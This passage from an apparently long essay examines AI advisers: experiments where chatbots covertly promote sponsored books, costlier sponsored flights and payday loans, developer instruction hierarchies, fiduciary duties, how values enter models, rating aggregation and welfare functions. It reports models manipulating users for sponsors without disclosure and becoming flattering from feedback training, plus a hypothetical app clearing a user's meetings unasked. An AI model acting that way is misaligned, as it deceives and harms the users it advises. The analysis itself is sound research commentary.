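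The separation between ads and answers may also become less clear. OpenAI has begun testing business-sponsored agents with selected advertisers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as exploring "more native" ways for businesses to deal with consumers in ChatGPT.

### Experiments on sponsored recommendations

Having a model promote products is far more effective than placing ads near its answers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it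 favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books people named that were sponsored, with people who noticed no bias scored as zero.

| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first on the search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by the chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
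| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, even in a chat, which is somewhat reassuring about ads that stay outside the answer. People's choices changed when the model's answers promoted the books. The model wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and it often attached warnings to the others or described them flatly. Making the alternatives look worse predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored book did, but this is only a correlation because the experiment didn't control which tactics the models used.

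Crawford and Sobel's homeowner discounts advice once she knows about the bias, but most of the people who learned of the bias from labels still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are not enough. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the labelled version ran in a separate study about two weeks after the unlabelled one, and participants lost almost nothing by following the chatbot. The sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched their request, and people may reasonably follow advice they know is biased when any of the options would do.

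The readers may have lost very little. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Even after the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. In a real shop, the main losers would be other writers, who would never learn that an adviser had talked readers out of buying their books.

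Clients lose out when an AI adviser recommends a sponsored product that is worse than the alternative. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a travel site's standing instructions, which mentioned its sponsors. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 12 models, ten of which anyone can download. The two flights were at similar times, but the sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, and rates for individual models ranged from 17 to 81 per cent. Travellers who always followed their advice would overpay by about $350 on average.

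When the traveller asked to book the cheaper airline by name, GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored alternative in 79 per cent of trials. In 71 per cent of those cases, it didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship.

Maier and colleagues found that travellers could protect themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. The ten models then recommended the sponsored flight only 1 per cent of the time, and the two OpenAI models never did. Travellers can compare prices in a table more easily than they can check a recommendation, and the model may be less likely to recommend the more expensive flight once it has written both prices down. This defence depends on the client knowing that she needs it, and it works best for products that differ mainly in price.

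In the most worrying test, models advised a client in financial distress while under standing instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted them in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 out of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would also count. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2 per cent, but 30 replies are too few to establish that. Even with an overcount of 10 per cent, the rate would be very high. Most of the models tested are small or old, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may behave better.

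### Whose instructions come first

The travel site's model was following instructions. Whether it should have followed them depends on how the developer ranks the parties, and the two best-known developers have published their rankings.

In the late 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI puts its own rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product with its models, then those of the user. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution uses the same order but describes it as degrees of trust rather than a strict ranking. Anthropic wants Claude to follow a business's reasonable instructions without being given a reason, roughly as a new employee would follow a manager's. It also wants Claude to refuse if Anthropic itself asks for something seriously unethical.

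These mainly rank instructions, and the party whose instructions come first need not be the one whose interests do. Both companies rule out advice slanted for their own profit. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue company revenue as a goal, and Anthropic tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when advising people, except to consider harm that Claude's own conduct could do to the company. Both also limit what a client can have a model do to other people.

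Anthropic is more explicit about what a business may not do to its own users. A business may restrict or adjust Claude's help, but it may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Whatever its instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deceive them in ways that harm them. A travel site could therefore have Claude discuss only its partner airlines, but could not have it lie about a cheaper flight. The flight experiments fall between these cases, because a model that recommends the more expensive flight first but states both prices correctly gives bad advice without lying.

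Published rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own developers' rules, with a model from the same developer as the judge. Anthropic's models complied 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. The test covered older models, and older rules in Anthropic's case. Some of the answers counted as failures were good ones. One OpenAI rule told models to give only generic advice in an emergency, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Still, a client who reads a developer's rules learns what the developer intends, but can't assume that every answer will follow them.

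### Treating developers as fiduciaries

Doctors, lawyers and trustees also know more than the people they serve, and could profit by misleading them. The law therefore imposes a fiduciary duty on them, which requires them to act loyally and carefully for the people whose interests they are entrusted with. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating digital service providers as "information fiduciaries", and in 2020 Aguirre and colleagues argued for "AI loyalty". *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) applies fiduciary theory to AI assistants that people use over weeks or months.

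Lange's argument starts from the developer's control over the system. The developer decides how it behaves, what it remembers and when it changes, and these decisions affect the client's time, judgement and mental health. The client is vulnerable because she can't inspect the training or check whose interests the system serves. She also comes to rely on it as she tells it more about herself.

But an employer has similar power over an employee without being a fiduciary, so Lange also requires an undertaking to act for the other person. He argues that developers give this undertaking through how they design a system, because one that seems attentive and concerned for the client encourages her to rely on it. Fiduciary law can hold a company to such an undertaking even if its terms of service deny it. Four duties follow from the undertaking.

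| Duty | What it governs | What it would require of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Whose interests the developer's decisions serve | Separate the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who shape the model's behaviour, and let outsiders review its training |
| Care | What the developer knows | Monitor conversations in bulk for harm that builds up too slowly for a client to notice, and act on it |
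| Good faith | The developer's reasons for changing the system | Record and review those reasons, and don't impose the company's own view of how clients should use the system |
| Candour | What the developer tells the client | Give notice and reasons before important changes, and don't let the system express commitments that the company won't keep |

A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because her judgement was conflicted. Similarly, a developer that trains a model to keep people talking is disloyal if this puts its own interest above theirs, even if a particular client enjoys every conversation and loses nothing. Not having to prove harm is useful because, as the book experiment showed, harm to the client can be hard to find.

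Fiduciary law requires a fiduciary to eliminate a conflict where possible. Otherwise she must neutralize it, so that it doesn't affect her judgement, and if she can't, she must stop the activity. A plan without ads eliminates the advertising conflict, and a strict separation of ads from answers might neutralize it. Lange thinks neutralizing is harder for AI companies than for financial advisers. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice she gives, but the developer's training may increase engagement, among other things.

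The duties can conflict. Detecting slow harms requires a developer to observe its clients more closely, which reduces their privacy. The duty of good faith also makes it harder to correct a model's faults. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often, believing this is good for them, and announces the change in advance. He counts this as a breach if users hadn't authorized it, even if the developer is right. But he also regards flattery as a failure of candour. A developer that has trained a flattering model may therefore have to make it less agreeable without imposing its own idea of how agreeable an assistant should be. Letting clients choose between settings, as he suggests, would help, although people who like flattery may choose to keep it.

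The duties Lange proposes arise from extended use, so they might not cover a traveller who consults a booking site's chatbot once, though the flight experiments suggest that she needs protection too. He also leaves open who, if anyone, owes these duties when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection to Balkin's proposal in 2019. A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and they can't be fully loyal to users as well if the company makes money by acting against users' interests. Khan and Pozen also worried that the fiduciary label would replace stronger measures. Lange replies that his version covers fewer relationships, requires changes inside the company and is meant to accompany regulation.

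Despite the objection, a company owned by shareholders can be a fiduciary. Investment firms have shareholders and still owe duties to their clients, because directors must pursue profit within the law. The objection is stronger against a business whose revenue depends on conduct that a duty of loyalty forbids. A developer funded by subscriptions could accept the duty and keep most of its income. But if a developer earned its money by having its model promote sponsors' products, a court that enforced the duty would in effect ban its business model. That counts against the proposal only if the business deserves to survive.

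Loyalty to the client can also harm everyone else. A perfectly loyal adviser would help the parent use a relative's address to get the school place. Human fiduciaries work within laws that protect other people, so a lawyer may not forge evidence for her client. Korinek and Balwit use the term "social alignment" for the wider task of aligning AI systems with society's interests. They think it requires enforcing existing norms on the systems' developers and operators, and designing new norms that apply directly to the systems. A duty owed only to clients doesn't settle the separate question of how much weight third parties' welfare should get.

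The affected party may also be a client of the same system. For example, a landlord may ask it how to justify a rent increase, and the tenant may ask it how to resist one. A law firm that found itself advising both would normally have to turn one of them away. A developer with more than a billion users can't do that, and usually has no way of knowing that the two conversations concern the same flat. It can keep the conversations separate and have the model help each client equally well. But if the law is unclear, the model's training will affect whether it tends to encourage landlords or tenants to stand firm. The developer can't choose between them out of loyalty to its client, because the landlord and the tenant are both clients.

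## Whose values an adviser learns and how disagreements are combined

When a landlord and a tenant both consult a model, which side it encourages depends partly on the values it learned in training. Those values come from the people who wrote its training text, rated its answers or drafted its rules, and these people often disagree.

### How values get into a model

A model first learns to continue existing text, so the people who wrote that text influence it before anyone else does. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this influence survives later training. The study examined ten reward models, which score answers during training. Some were built on Meta's Llama models and the others on Google's Gemma models. Each reward model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word,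 is the greatest thing ever?"

Researchers had noticed in earlier work that two reward models scored answers differently even though the same developer had trained both on the same human choices. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". Their later study found the same pattern more widely, with Llama-based models favouring words about individual achievement and Gemma-based models favouring words about relationships. The difference was already present in the underlying models before any training on ratings, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. One-word answers are very different from advice, and the experiments don't identify which texts caused the difference. But they show that two developers could hire the same raters and still get advisers with different leanings.

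The next stage, in which a model imitates example answers, also affects its values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked small Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics during this stage. One set of examples, WildChat, consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Training a Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came early. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks, hardly affected neutrality but made answers that supported immigration 15 percentage points more likely. GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, and Bhatia and colleagues think the Llama model learned this habit from WildChat. A model can therefore learn attitudes from an older model built by a different company.

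Bhatia and colleagues found that training on standard sets of ratings, which follows training on example answers, rarely changed the positions the examples had established. The preferred and rejected answers in these sets took nearly the same positions, so a rater's choice revealed little about values. When the researchers trained models on artificial pairs of answers with clearly different positions, the models' positions did change. Raters' influence is therefore limited by the answers they are shown.

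The developer's written rules also affect the model's values, and developers change these rules over time. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its rules as a document that the company revises as it learns from how the model is used and from public feedback.

Finally, developers may train on users' reactions, such as clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o more flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on these buttons had probably contributed. Such feedback gives most influence to people who use the product often and rate its answers. When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, the other person in the quarrel cannot rate the advice.

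### Whose answers models resemble

The first large measurements came from giving models opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from American polls to nine models. On most topics, the models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people than models trained only on text did. The answers of one model trained on human feedback showed over 99 per cent approval of Joe Biden. All nine models poorly represented the views of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

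In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to international surveys, using one of Anthropic's models. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. The people whose ratings were used to train it were mainly North American, but some of its written principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Its answers were less varied than those of the Americans it resembled. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. The researchers were surprised to find that the amount of training on ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions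 the model resembled. This is hard to reconcile with the shift that Santurkar and colleagues reported, though the two studies used different models and surveys.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people on psychological measures. The models' performance on cognitive tasks resembled that of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and the resemblance fell quickly with distance from those societies (a correlation of −0.70). According to IT Brief Australia, the team later repeated the analysis with newer models and Spanish translations, and the results barely changed.

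Recent models still have this problem. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, most of them students, rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the participants' ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For each scenario, the correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper.

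Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But these default answers were not especially close to what Americans had told the survey, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th closest out of 90 societies. Asking in the local language helped only a little. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the four models reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic.

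The lean appears in advice as well as in survey answers. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports an audit of 840 replies by three leading models to personal dilemmas from people in ten countries. Compared with each country's answers to the World Values Survey, a large international study of beliefs, the advice favoured the individual over the group. The gap was largest in Nigeria and on marriage and gender roles. In Japan the advice leaned the other way, apparently because the models relied on a traditional stereotype. Such a gap isn't always a fault, since a Nigerian woman who asks about a marriage her family opposes may want a view that her family won't give her.

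Models sometimes show the bias even when they answer correctly. *Location Not Found* (2026) found that an average of 17.5 per cent of responses gave the correct local answer but added American norms that nobody had asked about.

Researchers can be more confident about the general direction in which models' values lean than about the position of any one model. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to place 12 models on a map of the world's values, with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all landed in the self-expressive half. But rewording the instructions to sound friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units, about the distance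 between some countries. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, found that the framing of a question could shift a model's score by more than 20 per cent of the scale, although the ranking of their 20 models stayed broadly the same. Claims that one model leans further towards secular values than another are therefore safer than claims that a model shares the values of a particular country.

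Comparing models with national averages also hides how much people in the same country disagree. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests and chose between answers that reflected different values. For example, a reply to someone struggling with a loss might appeal to their faith or say that healing takes time. People's choices varied widely in every country. The English answers of 21 leading models fell almost entirely in a secular and self-expressive region that contained only 41 per cent of people's scores.

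### Why pooling ratings is a vote

Even a perfectly representative group of raters would disagree, but training needs a single score for each answer. The developer therefore has to use some form of preference aggregation, a rule that turns many people's rankings into one ranking or choice. Different rules can produce different winners from the same rankings.

Suppose a woman tells an adviser that her father wants her to turn down a job abroad. The adviser could tell her to decide for herself (answer X), set out both sides without making a recommendation (answer Y), or tell her to give her father's wishes great weight (answer Z).

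| Share of raters | Ranking | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | X, then Y, then Z | They value independence and dislike pressure from families |
| 35% | Y, then Z, then X | They want a balanced answer, or failing that a cautious one |
| 25% | Z, then X, then Y | They value family duty, but think any clear advice is better than none |

If the developer counts only first choices, X wins. If it compares the answers in pairs, it finds that 65 per cent of raters prefer X to Y, 75 per cent prefer Y to Z, and 60 per cent prefer Z to X. Whichever answer the model gives, most raters would have preferred a particular one of the others. A third method, the Borda count, gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. With 100 raters, Y wins with 110 points, against 105 for X and 85 for Z.

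The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer rule can't remove this difficulty. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Three conditions on such a rule seem reasonable. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should place it higher. The group's order of two options should depend only on how each person orders those two. No single person's ranking should always prevail. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all three conditions. The Borda count violates the second. Without answer Z, X would beat Y by 65 to 35, but adding Z puts Y ahead of X even though nobody has changed their mind about the two.

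Some patterns of disagreement are easier to handle. Suppose everyone placed the answers on a line from independence (X) to duty (Z), with Y in the middle, and preferred answers closer to their own position. The 25 per cent who favour Z would then rank Y second, and Y would beat X by 60 to 40 and Z by 75 to 25. The circle appears only because these raters dislike a noncommittal answer more than one that favours independence.

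Developers who train on ratings are implicitly using a voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard preference learning, in which the reward model has no information about who made each choice, ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. If raters see every pair equally often and there is enough data, the answer with the highest average win rate gets the highest score. Suppose Y wins 35 per cent of its comparisons with X and 75 per cent with Z, for an average of 55 per cent. If X averages 52.5 per cent and Z 42.5 per cent, Y ranks first.

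Fitting the usual formula for reward models to these choices gives scores of about 0.13 for Y, 0.07 for X and −0.20 for Z. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will prefer Y to X about 52 per cent of the time, but 65 per cent of them prefer X. Further training widens these small differences, as in the earlier example of flattery. If the language model starts out equally likely to give each answer, and β is again 0.1, ideal training would make it give Y about 65 per cent of the time, X 33 per cent and Z 2 per cent, although a quarter of the raters put Z first.

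Because a Borda count depends on which other options are available, the choice of answers to be rated can influence the winner. A language model usually writes those answers. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers to the same request, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer with traditional values. If Z almost never appears, raters mostly compare X with Y, so X wins, and raters who prefer Z rarely get to choose it. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, traditional answers appeared in 60 per cent of sets, and training on such sets taught models a wider range of preferences.

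Raters can sometimes get the result they want by lying. If 10 of the 40 raters who favour X claim to prefer Z to Y, Y falls to 100 points and Z rises to 95, so X wins with 105. If all 40 lie this way, Z wins with 125, the result they like least. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that training on ratings creates this incentive. Paid raters probably have little reason to act on it, but an organized campaign using feedback buttons might.

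Choices between two answers also don't show how much each answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college and learns from their feedback whether to mention Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Suppose, in invented units of benefit, that 80 per cent of the students are well off and lose 1 unit by reading about the grants, while the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning the grants benefits students by 1.2 units on average, but four out of five raters vote against it. The developer could ask people how strongly they feel, but would then have to decide whether one student's "10" means the same as another's.

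Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of just one. The developer could tell from a wide range that raters disagree or are judging by different standards, but would still have to decide what the AI should say.

### Serving people who disagree

A developer can try to serve people with different values instead of looking for one winning answer. Researchers call this aim pluralistic alignment. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues described models that present the range of reasonable views, adapt to a particular person or group, or give each answer as often as people in a given population would.

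An adviser that shows the range of reasonable views no longer recommends what to do. For the woman with the job offer, its answer would be much like answer Y, which a quarter of the raters liked least. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. For example, some families don't let a daughter work abroad without her father's permission. A developer has to either treat this rule as a respectable view or leave it out and impose its own view on clients who accept the rule.

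In principle, an adviser that adapts to each client could give everyone the answer she prefers, but it would first have to find out what she values. Knowing her nationality is a poor substitute for asking her. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey and compared the answers with those of people in 13 countries. The table shows two ways the researchers mentioned a country, and how much of the gap between a model's default answers and people's answers each one closed.

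| Model | Told that the user comes from the country | Asked to predict how a person from the country would answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −2% (the gap grew) | 11% |

Most of the models could apparently predict a country's opinions better than their answers to users from that country suggest. Wedgwood and colleagues hadn't asked them to adapt to the user, so the small changes in the first column don't mean they failed to follow instructions. It may even be better not to adapt, because a model that guesses users' views from their nationality can stereotype. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model answered "morally unacceptable" about 74 per cent of the time, while only about 31 per cent of Russians gave that answer.

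An adviser that adapts to its client is less likely to challenge her, even if it understands her perfectly. Santurkar and colleagues warn that models which can be steered towards a group's opinions may deepen polarization and create echo chambers. The adviser also adopts any indifference its client has to other people, as Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would with the man who wanted his sister to look after their mother.

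A model that matched the population would answer X to 40 per cent of the women who asked, Y to 35 per cent and Z to 25 per cent. No view would disappear, but each woman would get her answer at random. If the women's own preferences followed the same pattern, the chance of a woman getting her first choice would be 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 34.5 per cent. Always answering X would raise that to 40 per cent. Matching a population makes more sense for a researcher simulating a survey than for someone who wants advice. Such a model would also reproduce the population's prejudices and factual mistakes.

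Current models don't match populations well. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models told to answer as a "typical person" answered like people in Catholic European countries, with much less variation than real people show. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites an experiment by Boelaert and colleagues in which models gave nearly the same spread of answers whichever social group they were imitating. A model can get a national average roughly right by relying on assumptions about the country, without capturing what individual people there think.

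### Rules written by the public

A developer can also ask the public what rules the model should follow, instead of having them rate its answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The organizers kept principles that had support across groups with different opinions, and Anthropic trained a model on them. The two organizations called the method Collective Constitutional AI. The public's principles and Anthropic's overlapped by about half, and the public's put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The resulting model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's principles and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

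This method lets people inspect the rules, which they can't do with a reward model's scores. But selecting principles for broad support tends to keep general ones and remove contested ones. One of the public's principles was to prefer balanced information that reflects all sides. Applying it to the woman's question would favour answer Y, even though 65 per cent of the raters in the example prefer X. People can sincerely support a principle and dislike the advice it produces, so a panel would do better to see sample answers before it votes.

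OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its existing rules, found that the two largely agreed, and changed some rules where they didn't. The public therefore reacted to the company's rules instead of writing its own, and OpenAI decided which disagreements led to changes. The sample is also too small to represent most countries, since 1,000 people spread evenly across 190 countries would be about five from each.

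A panel still needs a voting rule, so Arrow's theorem applies to its decisions too. Discussion before the vote, which an AI system can help mediate, may reduce disagreement enough to avoid circular majorities. The model then has to interpret what the panel writes, and an instruction to respect local customs would achieve little if the model can't tell Algerian norms from Saudi ones.

### Norms for a role instead of preferences

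Each of these methods starts from what people prefer or would vote for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. A preference for one answer over another doesn't reveal the values behind it. Two raters may both choose Z, one because she believes that daughters should obey their fathers and the other because she thinks the job sounds like a scam. If both then learned that the employer was genuine, only the second would change her answer. A reward model trained only on their original choices couldn't tell the two raters apart.

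People may also have no settled ranking to report. Someone who cares about both her career and her father may be unable to put them on one scale, and a form that makes her choose will record a preference she didn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think standard models of rational choice, which assume a complete ranking, leave out this kind of conflict between values.

A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva makes the related complaint that when people in AI talk about a system that shares human values, they usually mean one that satisfies the user's preferences. In its hypothetical example, an app designed to be its user's best friend decides that she is stressed and clears all her meetings, including those she has to attend. The post adds that deciding whose preferences to include is a moral and political choice.

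Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social role, which the people affected by the system would negotiate and agree on. For an adviser, such norms might include asking about the client's circumstances, warning her of serious risks, leaving the decision to her and refusing to help her deceive other people. Raters who disagree about X, Y and Z could accept all of these, just as patients with very different religious beliefs can accept that a doctor must get their consent before operating. Norms can also protect those who can't state preferences, such as infants and animals, if someone speaks for them in the negotiations.

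One objection is that people disagree about roles too. A counsellor typically avoids telling a client what to do, while a friend may tell her bluntly. When responding to the Reddit posts van Nuenen studied, the models behaved more like counsellors and the humans more like blunt friends. Neither style suits everyone, and van Nuenen points out that the community's readiness to tell people to leave a relationship assumes they have their own money and somewhere else to go.

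People may agree on norms more easily than on answers, because they can accept a fair procedure without knowing whom it will favour in a particular case. But a norm that most people in a role accept can still serve others badly. In the early 1960s, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer and considered this good practice, though many patients wanted to know. An adviser built on those doctors' norms would have hidden the diagnosis, and its developer would have had to ask patients about their preferences to discover that the norm was wrong.

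## Whose welfare counts in the advice

Before a developer can ask patients, raters or citizens what they want, it has to decide whom to ask, and many of those affected by the advice cannot answer. Companies' statements of purpose don't settle who counts. OpenAI's *Charter* commits the company to artificial general intelligence that "benefits all of humanity", which may or may not include people born next century. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), which advised the company's charitable arm, observed that "all" too often ends up meaning "some".

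It is also unclear what counts as benefit and how to weigh one person's gain against another's. OpenAI wants a future in which everyone can have an excellent life (*Public policy agenda*, 2026), but this goal gives no guidance on whom to help first. The company also accepts in *Our principles* that it may sometimes have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, and such a trade will usually help some people more than others.

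### One budget, three answers

A welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes by how well off each counted individual is in them. Suppose a council official can fund one of three programmes and asks an adviser which would do the most good. Welfare is scored from 0, for a life neither good nor bad for the person living it, to 100. The figures are invented.

| Programme | Who gains | Change in each person's welfare | Total gain | Gain in the sum of square roots |
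|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 well-off residents | 80 to 90 | 10,000 | 543 |
| B | 1,000 poor residents | 20 to 26 | 6,000 | 627 |
| C | 5,000 people who will live there later, whatever the official chooses | 50 to 53 | 15,000 | 1,045 |

If the adviser counts only living people and adds up their gains, as a utilitarian would, it recommends A. If it adds up the square roots of people's welfare instead, it recommends B. The square root rises more slowly as welfare rises, so an extra unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Philosophers call this approach prioritarianism.

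Counting later people fully makes C the best choice under both rules. Giving them half weight reduces C's scores to 7,500 and 523, so the adviser again recommends A under one rule and B under the other. The adviser could make all of these recommendations from the same perfect forecasts.

The square-root rule also depends on where the scale starts. If the official added 100 to everyone's score, A would beat B by 368 to 271, although nobody's life would be any different. Simple addition avoids this problem, but both rules assume that a unit of welfare means the same for a rich person as for a poor one.

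### When the number of people varies

Programme C's beneficiaries will exist whatever the official decides, but decisions about housing, childcare or climate can change how many people are ever born. Suppose one plan leads to 100 people, each with a welfare of 80, and another leads to 200 people, each with a welfare of 50. The first plan has the higher average welfare, but the second has the higher total, by 10,000 to 8,000.

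In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that the total view ranks an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above a large population of thriving people. He called this the repugnant conclusion. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 80 each have a total welfare of 800 billion, but a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 1,000 billion.

Small steps can lead people who have never accepted the total view towards the same conclusion. If 100 people have a welfare of 80, adding 100 others at 40 doesn't seem to make things worse, because the newcomers have lives worth living and nobody else loses anything. Giving everyone 62 instead then seems better, because it raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality. Together, these judgments imply that 200 people at 62 are better than 100 at 80, and repeating the steps leads to ever larger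 populations with ever lower welfare.

The alternatives also have problems. On the average view, if 100 people are at 80, adding one person in torment, at −20, is better than adding 100 people at 70, because it lowers the average less. A "critical level" view subtracts a fixed amount, such as 30, from each person's welfare before adding. On this view, the 100 people at 80 are a better outcome than the 200 at 50, but it also implies that the poor residents in the budget example, who are at 20, made the world worse by being born.

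Others hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Nobody misses out by never being born, so on this view we need not create a trillion people. Parfit objected that large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If a country uses up its resources, the people who live there in 200 years will be poor, but most of them would not have existed under a more careful policy. If their lives are still worth living, the waste was not worse for them.

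Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that most people find hard to reject. An adviser that compares populations of different sizes therefore has to accept at least one conclusion that many clients will find unacceptable, and it should tell them which one it has accepted.

### What makes a life go better

Welfare appears in these sums as a number, with no account of what the number measures. Suppose a man in his eighties could move to a care home where he would be cheerful and have company, or stay in his own house, where he would be lonelier but could finish writing a history of his village. If welfare is pleasure, he should move. If it is the satisfaction of desires, he should probably stay, provided he wants to finish the book more than he wants company. On a third theory, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement,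 are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, so he has reasons both to move and to stay.

On the pleasure theory, a happy illusion would be as good for him as a happy life. The theory of objective goods requires someone to decide which goods belong on the list. The desire theory gives the wrong answer when people have learned to expect little. If the poor residents in the budget example have stopped wanting things they can't afford, a survey of satisfied desires might score them at 60 instead of 20. Programme B would then raise them to 66, and the square-root rule would favour A by 543 to 378.

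OpenAI's policy agenda refers to people achieving their goals, learning more and being happier, which roughly covers all three theories without ranking them. Welfare functions also count only the welfare of individuals. Lawfare criticizes Anthropic's constitution for building in this assumption, which it considers typical of Western, educated and rich societies. If a client thinks that a family or a community can flourish or decline in its own right, an adviser may leave that collective welfare out.

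### People in other countries

If the poor people in programme B live abroad, the official may think they should count for less. Residents pay the council's taxes and live under its rules, so it has special duties to them. But nobody chooses where to be born, and an illness hurts as much in one country as in another. Under the square-root rule, B still beats A as long as foreigners count for at least 87 per cent as much as residents. Special duties may also matter more for helping than for harming. Many people who would spend local taxes on local residents would still object if the council dumped its waste across a border to save a little money.

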